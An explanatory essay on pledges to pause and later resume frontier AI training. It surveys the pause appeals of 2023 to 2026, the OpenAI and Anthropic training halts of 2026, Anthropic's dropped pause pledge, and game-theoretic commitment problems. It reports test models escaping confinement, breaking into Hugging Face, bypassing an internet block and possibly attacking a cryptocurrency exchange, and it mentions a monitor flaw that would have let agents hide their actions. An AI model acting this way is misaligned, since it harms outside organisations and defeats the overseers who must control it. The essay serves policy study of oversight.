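# Verifiable commitments to pause AI development and later resume it, and the capacity needed to resume

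## What does a promise to pause AI development and later resume it involve?

A pause in AI development means that the parties stop a defined part of the work, such as large training runs, and intend to resume it later. They must keep the ability to resume while the work is stopped. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute brought the idea to a wide public with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling for a pause of at least six months, but nobody paused. In 2026 the leading AI companies took up the subject, and two of them halted parts of their own work for weeks at a time.

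A promise to pause AI development applies to building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the West and several developers in China.

### How a frontier model is made

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. Producing good weights takes compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Development happens in stages, and a company can halt one stage while continuing the others.

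In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model trillions of fragments of text, and has it predict each next fragment. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per weight per fragment, so a model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Proposals to limit the size of training runs usually set the limit as a total number of operations.

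During a training run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can continue, so stopping loses little progress. A company can halt a run in March and resume it in September from the same training state. However, the checkpoint doesn't contain what the engineers remember about the run, such as why it crashed in February.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage needs a pretrained model, but it can be an old one, so a company that has stopped pretraining can still make its existing models more capable.

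Staff then test how skilled and how dangerous the model is. Tests carry risks of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their confined environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company "paused" its testing while it strengthened the confinement.

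The last stage is release, which usually happens in two steps, first to the company's own staff and then to the public. Internal use matters for a pause because a model that is never released to the public can still speed up the development of its successor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

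The companies have halted these stages separately. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning at OpenAI in August 2026, during which the company's largest planned training run also stayed on hold. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and separately delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new ones. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that it has paused unless the company names the stage.

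### Three promises

A promise to pause AI development and later resume it combines promises to stop, to stay able to restart, and to restart only on agreed terms. Different people want each of these, and their reasons partly conflict.

The promise to stop matters most to people who expect AI to advance faster than anyone learns to control it. It also matters to every developer, though each cares mainly about the others' promises. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Its offer therefore can't take effect until verification exists, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping its promise.

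Readiness is the ability to restart a halted activity within a stated time and to a stated standard. Governments that fear a rival are the parties most likely to insist on it. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours slowing down, but he too holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A government that thinks this way has reason to refuse any pause that would leave it unprepared if the other side cheated or withdrew. It will want to keep its chips working and its engineers in practice, but so would a party that meant to cheat.

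Two camps want nearly opposite guarantees about resumption. One fears that a pause will never end. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy signed a staff letter in favour of pacing AI development, then promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and warned of a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates", in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The other camp fears AI itself and doesn't want development to restart early. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

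A pause can end on a fixed date or when a condition is met. A fixed date reassures people who fear a permanent ban, but the danger may be no smaller by then. Tying the end to a condition reassures people who fear AI, but if nobody can meet the condition, the pause becomes a permanent ban. Either way, someone has to rule on whether the terms have been met. Anthropic said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

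### What a pause is not

In a slowdown, AI development continues at a lower rate. Amodei prefers the word "pacing", and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. That definition covers both a full stop and a mild delay, which may be part of why people like the term.

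In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a slowdown measure under which it will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one. Reuters notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. The rule stops only that use of the new model. The delay to pretraining is harder to classify. It is a pause for the single training run but a slowdown for the company, because the rest of the company's work continued.

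A permanent ban has no promised end, so nobody needs to keep the ability to restart, and letting that ability decay would be a success. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition but names conditions for lifting it, so the prohibition is a pause of unknown length. It also covers only superintelligence. The 2023 letter was similarly narrow, and Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter implied no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

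A delayed release holds back a model that already exists. According to AFP, the US government cited national security earlier in 2026 to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until the government reversed its orders. Such an order keeps a model from customers but does not by itself stop the developer from training the next one or using the finished one in-house.

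Who makes the promise also matters. A company's pledge binds it only for as long as its management chooses. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), contains an unusually strong pledge to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a joint pledge to set up internal controls, external audits and oversight by company boards. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

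Companies could also promise one another to slow down. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them in September 2026 to do so immediately through a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

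A law binds every company in a country, even those that object, and the state can punish those that break it. It does not apply to developers abroad, and a later legislature can repeal it. A treaty binds states, each of which must then control its own companies, and the parties must agree on how to check on one another. A moratorium is the loosest form. It is a declared suspension, often voluntary and without inspections. The first well-known call for an AI pause used the word for its fallback proposal.

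### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols under outside audit. The letter did not specify how anyone would verify the pause, or whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were not ready.

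Altman complained at the time that the letter lacked technical detail and did not make clear where a pause was needed, as Inc. Russia recalled in 2026. Looking back, Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous models to come. When the six months ended, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited hearings in the US Congress, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and considerable public concern. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, observed that no new laws had passed.

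On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of it is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. The best Claude model achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not measure the speed of real training runs. Favaro and Clark argue that if the trend continues, AI systems could eventually design and build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people might lose control of it.

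Anthropic asked for the option to slow down or temporarily pause AI development, not for an immediate pause, and promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. Those systems would have to show that well-resourced laboratories in several countries had all stopped under the same conditions. According to the essay, this is hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, but arms control regimes took decades to build. A single company could pause tomorrow, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change which company leads.

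OpenAI followed within days, when Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement does not use the word "pause", and its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

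The letter now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduced found that roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its mild wording allowed people who disagree about much else to sign it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI and wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, signed it, and so did viemccoy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too soft.

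Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In June Anthropic had wanted the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He now wants a law with speed limits. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety grows, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Growing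 confidence would be the cap's relaxation condition, meaning a term that loosens a limit once something has happened, but it is a vague one.

These appeals barely discuss readiness to resume. Their arguments concern whether to stop and sometimes when to restart, and they seem to assume that restarting would work.

### The case against pausing at all

The most common objection concerns China. Trump holds that a slowdown would let China catch up, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering", TechRadar reported. This is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a pause that both could check. A long pause would also delay benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and a long pause would leave other families in that position. Critics also distrust the motives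 of the companies discussing a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the June essay came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing at a valuation near $1 trillion, and Altman himself has said that a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If that is right, there is little reason to pause. Suspicion about motives is a weaker argument against a pause, but it is a good reason not to let the companies certify their own.

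## What did the AI training pauses of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly took unauthorised actions on the internet, including breaking into other organisations' computers. Both companies halted parts of their own work in response, and OpenAI did so again in September. In November Anthropic postponed its next large training run, although no incident had prompted it. All four halts were voluntary, and each company set its own terms.

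OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first halt. Anthropic described its summer halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for its September pause. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* covers the November delay.

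| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks; some cybersecurity tests | All training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, until 1 October | Pretraining of the next model, from November to January at the earliest |
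| **What went on** | Smaller training runs and tests | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Work on less capable models | Smaller experiments |
| **Trigger** | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that the coming Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Four incidents during cybersecurity tests | An agent got round an internet block | No incident; a higher safety standard |
| **Condition for restarting** | New security controls; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | A working monitor or a manual review for each environment | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attack tests | Enough progress on protecting weights and on alignment |
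| **Who judged** | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **What outsiders could check** | The incident, during a short visit | The incidents, under a later agreement | One software flaw that the tests uncovered | Nothing so far |

### How the halts worked

OpenAI's first halt had several parts, which ended at different times. Right after the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could restart. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, the two-week stop to reinforcement learning was over, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The largest planned run was also on hold until smaller runs had produced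 more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend.

The company also introduced stricter monitoring. Detectors now read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model has been doing. The most serious alerts go to staff, who have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

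A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were unsure whether it should have. According to Business Standard, someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then halted its other work on its most capable models and permanently abandoned the affected model's training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. This is the best evidence from 2026 on how well a company judges whether it is ready to resume training, because OpenAI had resumed in the belief that its environments were secure enough and was wrong about at least one of them.

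The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when staff stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider halt afterwards and disclosed it on 25 September, so it lasted between six and 11 days. In the meantime, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which engineers repaired before training restarted.

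Anthropic's summer halt was narrower. Reinforcement learning uses many separate environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, so the company could suspend only the risky ones. During the halt it built a monitor for escape attempts and took care not to train the model to evade it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

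In April Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, because it was creating them faster than staff could vet them. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated those only after repair. The freeze did not stop training itself, but in April, as in August, Anthropic applied the condition for restarting to each environment individually. An outsider with the list could check such a condition much more easily than a general assurance that training is safe again.

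The November delay is at least six weeks long. Anthropic is aiming for January but will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At the same time, he announced the 14-day wait for new models, during which researchers may still use a model for safety work once the company considers it safe for internal use. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step towards the speed limits that Amodei wants.

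Companies also held back finished models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a smaller case, in which the company withdrew its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure. It restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring.

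### What outsiders could see

Outside researchers were given access to both companies' records, but only to explain the incidents. In August, three people went to OpenAI from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to look at more data, so they spent six days there in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's pause began in late July, so the investigation could not confirm that anything had stopped.

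Anthropic gave METR more generous terms for its investigation, which is also about the incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic plans to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

METR and Redwood came closest to checking a restart in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which they reported on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training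 had by then been running again for three weeks, and OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until the next day. Outsiders can confirm one product of the halt, because the maintainers of Brotli, a widely used compression tool, published a record of a flaw that the attack tests found in it. The record is evidence that the testing took place, but it doesn't show that the training clusters were idle.

The delay in disclosure also misled people about who had stopped. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its halt four days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as diverging. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also suspended higher-risk training for several weeks. That suspension was probably under way,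 or had just ended, when the press was contrasting the two companies. A rival that had promised to slow down if Anthropic did would not have known that this condition had been met.

Outsiders were more successful at detecting failures. Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, Kahn reported. Outsiders can find the traces an attack leaves on the victim's computers, but a company that quietly kept training through an announced pause would leave no such traces.

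Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer halts a good first step. He said in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not only ad hoc decisions. The halts did not meet that standard, because outsiders could neither predict from published rules when a company would stop or restart nor confirm that it had.

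Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive. She argued that pacing means developers giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay. That is a sensible safety rule, but it is harder to verify than a six-month pause because there is no agreed measure of "more evidence of alignment". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. If he is right, even the company may not know whether it has met its condition.

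Amodei wants to put outside evaluators inside the companies permanently. He proposed this as a first step in September, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), and in November he asked for a law that would give evaluators access like an employee's. These evaluators could at least see whether a training run had stopped, which no visitor in 2026 was assigned to check.

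### Did the companies keep the ability to restart?

The 2026 pauses showed that OpenAI and Anthropic could resume training after halts of this length. OpenAI restarted twice, and Anthropic had restarted most of its suspended training by the end of August. The chips and most of the staff stayed in place, and smaller runs kept people in practice. Neither company published its restart time, which is the time from the decision to resume until the activity works again. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, but the company spent much of that time looking for flaws and repairing them, and it is unknown how much went to getting the systems running again.

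The work that resumed also differed somewhat from the work that had stopped. OpenAI required workloads that run untrusted code to move into stronger isolation, and the most sensitive ones could not restart until they had moved. A pause meant to make training safer will usually make part of the old set-up unusable on purpose, and engineers have to rebuild that part before they can resume.

Anthropic moved skilled people to other work on a larger scale. In the spring it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its former work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic did not report how many people went back or how long they took to regain their earlier pace. This is still the only example from 2026 of a company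 stating in advance the conditions for reassigned staff to return.

The November transfer affects work more central to building models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, and Mathur reports that they include some senior technical team leaders. The published accounts of this transfer give no criteria for ending it.

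Six weeks away from pretraining is unlikely to weaken these people's skills much, and part of their new work contributes directly to the postponed run. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments during the delay, while smaller experiments continue. For now, the company has reassigned the people it needs to resume but has not lost them. If the delay grew to a year or two, some of the team leaders might have new careers, and the company would have to rely more on small experiments to preserve its knowledge of large runs. The events of 2026 provide no evidence on how well that would work.

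OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left by mid-August, though Axios did not attribute the departures to the halt. Freedman thought that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Losses like these wouldn't stop a company from restarting its training clusters, but they could make it less able to judge whether it should, because a restart that depends on evidence of alignment needs people who can assess that evidence.

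### The written pledge that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic once had a written rule for pausing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. Williams and Freund analysed the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. On paper, the rule had both a trigger for pausing and a condition for resuming, and Anthropic announced both in advance. Neither company announced both in advance for any of the 2026 halts.

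The rule was less strict than many readers believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

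On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. The new version separates measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from measures it recommends to the whole industry. Protection strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is in the second group. In place of the pause commitment, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where those are more effective and cost about the same. Its existing safeguards stayed in force.

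Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe", the company wrote in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. Its second reason gets less attention. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop completely, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Any developer that measures for itself whether it has reached the trigger for a pause would have the same incentive, which is a strong reason to have someone else do the measuring.

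Critics accepted much of this reasoning but still objected. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, but considers an open retreat more honest than a silent one. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rule, but thought an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious. They expected a weaker reaction to a report in which the company concedes that the risk is unacceptable and continues anyway. They also pointed out that Anthropic largely evaluates itself under the new system, but on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

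Anthropic has since revised the policy often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision may well improve a safety policy, but it makes the policy a poor guarantee for anyone who has to plan around it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar weakness. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and it was rewriting the framework at the time.

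Anthropic suspended some training within six months of dropping its promise to pause, and it later delayed a major run without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Evidently, the company did not need a written pledge to halt briefly. But these halts caused delays of weeks, and its argument in February concerned stops long enough to lose its place at the frontier. Nothing in 2026 tested whether any company would accept that loss.

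### Were the pauses marketing?

Both companies had a commercial interest in looking careful while they reportedly prepared to list their shares. Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety while trying not to slow down enough to lose customers. Gizmodo accused them of paying "lip service" to global guardrails while continuing their own development. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had raised a similar suspicion before the pauses, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

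Sincerity is hard to test from outside, but the companies seem more likely to have stopped because their systems were insecure, and then made the best of it in public, than to have staged the halts for publicity. A publicity stunt would normally begin with an announcement, but OpenAI announced its first halt after the two-week stop had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of the training had already resumed. The summer halts also followed real break-ins that the companies had to deal with. A commentator who posts as Roon wondered whether the halts were a success for the staff letter on pacing, and added that next time the companies should act before an incident. Amodei stressed in November that Anthropic was doing this.

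The companies' defenders reply that the pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring requires extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, noted that this is not 20% of all the company's inference, but still called it a substantial tax and suspected that the market would have reacted strongly if the company had been listed. Anthropic's product teams stopped work on most new features during the spring reassignment, which is the closest thing on record to giving up sales. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge competitive costs. The pauses clearly used compute and engineers' time and caused some delay. They plausibly reduced revenue too, but this is unproven, since neither company has published an estimate of lost revenue and no outsider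 appears to have made one.

The November delay is potentially the most expensive of the four and the hardest to assess, because Anthropic measured it against an internal schedule that outsiders had not seen. A company whose chips or data were not ready in November could describe the resulting delay as caution. There is no sign that this happened, and Anthropic is unlikely to have moved more than 100 people just to disguise a late project. An auditor who had seen the schedule in October could have ruled it out.

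## Why are such promises hard to believe?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each company could end its own at any time. A pause among rivals would have to last longer and hold even when one of them could gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party wants others to believe its promise today but will have good reason to break it later, and everyone can see that in advance. Sincerity doesn't solve the problem, because a government that means its promise today may still be tempted to break it in two years, or may have been replaced by then.

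### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who tells the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer has bet a third person $5,000 that he won't pay more, and the bet is enforceable, his claim becomes true, because any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can cancel it.

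A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain. Schelling thought people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat, but often have no way to make one. For example, a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner may find no way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. Businesses can use the courts to make their promises believable. Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a company's privileges, because without it the company could not make a believable promise to repay a loan. No court can force a state to keep a pause, so states need other ways to make their promises believable.

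One of Schelling's suggestions is to attach the promise to something visible, even if it isn't what the parties care about, as employers do when they pay a commission on sales because they can't measure effort. A pause meant to stop dangerous AI would in practice limit something countable, such as the number of operations in a training run. But a limit on pretraining alone would not cover reinforcement learning on older models.

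Schelling also advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room for judgement as possible, because visible loopholes weaken a commitment. The same is true of promises. Anthropic's old pause rule had such a loophole in its exception for an "extreme emergency", because any rival reading the rule knew that Anthropic would decide what counted as an emergency.

The parties can also split a bargain into small pieces. Two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does may each wait for the other to pay first. If they take turns giving small sums, neither risks more than one instalment. Rival developers could start with a one-month pause and extend it each time both had complied. However, splitting the pause this way helps less if a single secret training run could be decisive.

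Schelling's most drastic suggestion was that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. The equivalent for AI would be to dismantle the data centres. That would make the promise to stop very believable, but it would also make the promise to stay able to restart worthless, so a pause that is meant to end can't use the strongest commitment device available.

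### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can undermine its own plans by always doing what is best at the time. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) calls this the time consistency problem. One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government can announce that it will never build levees, but people know it will protect their houses once they are built, so they build them and the government pays for the levees.

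Their second example is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely, so the best policy is then to cancel the patent. If inventors expected this, they would have much less reason to invent.

In the paper's two-period model, S measures how well society does, x₁ and x₂ are what people do in each period, and π₂ is the government's policy in the second period. A government that waits until then to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, so it ignores this term:

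(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The term measures how much the expected policy changed people's earlier behaviour, and what that change was worth to society. Deciding afresh each time gives the best overall result only if the term is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem.

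A government's promise to let AI development restart on agreed terms could fail in the same way, either because it refuses a restart after the terms are met or because it allows one before then. Suppose the government tells developers that they may resume once they have met a list of safety conditions, and they stop and do the work. The government then has the benefit of both the pause and the safety work, and if any danger remains, its best move may be to add another condition. This is the patent problem, and it is what people who fear a permanent pause have in mind. The opposite failure is like the flood plain example. Developers who expect the government to relent could keep building data centres during the pause, and the more they had invested in idle data centres, the harder it would be for the government to refuse a restart.

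The promise to stay ready can fail without anyone behaving badly. A government might promise to pay for idle chips and practice runs throughout a pause to win over its military and AI companies. Once the pause begins, the government can save a little money each year by cutting the practice runs, with no visible consequences until it needs to restart.

Kydland and Prescott recommended binding policymakers to rules. But an AI rule written in 2026 may rely on a measure of danger that is useless by 2028. An official with the power to correct the measure could also use that power to evade the rule.

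### Rivals with nobody above them

A legislature can at least bind officials with a law, but states have no authority above them. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states may still fail to reach one. They hide or exaggerate their strength, and they can't commit themselves to keeping a deal.

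He compared them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings keep many business partners honest, but they don't help here because the first betrayal kills its victim.

In the model, state A wins a war with probability p₁ if it attacks first and p₂ if it attacks second, and war does damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B. No peaceful settlement can hold if p₁ − p₂ > c_A + c_B. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, and war does each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake. A then needs at least 60% of the stake to stay peaceful. B wins 60% of the time when it strikes first, so it needs at least 50%, and no division can satisfy both. In an AI pause, a secret restart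 could act like a first strike. If starting early gave a big enough lead, no rival could rely on the promise to stop.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914, when they apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable settlements and so make other disputes more dangerous.

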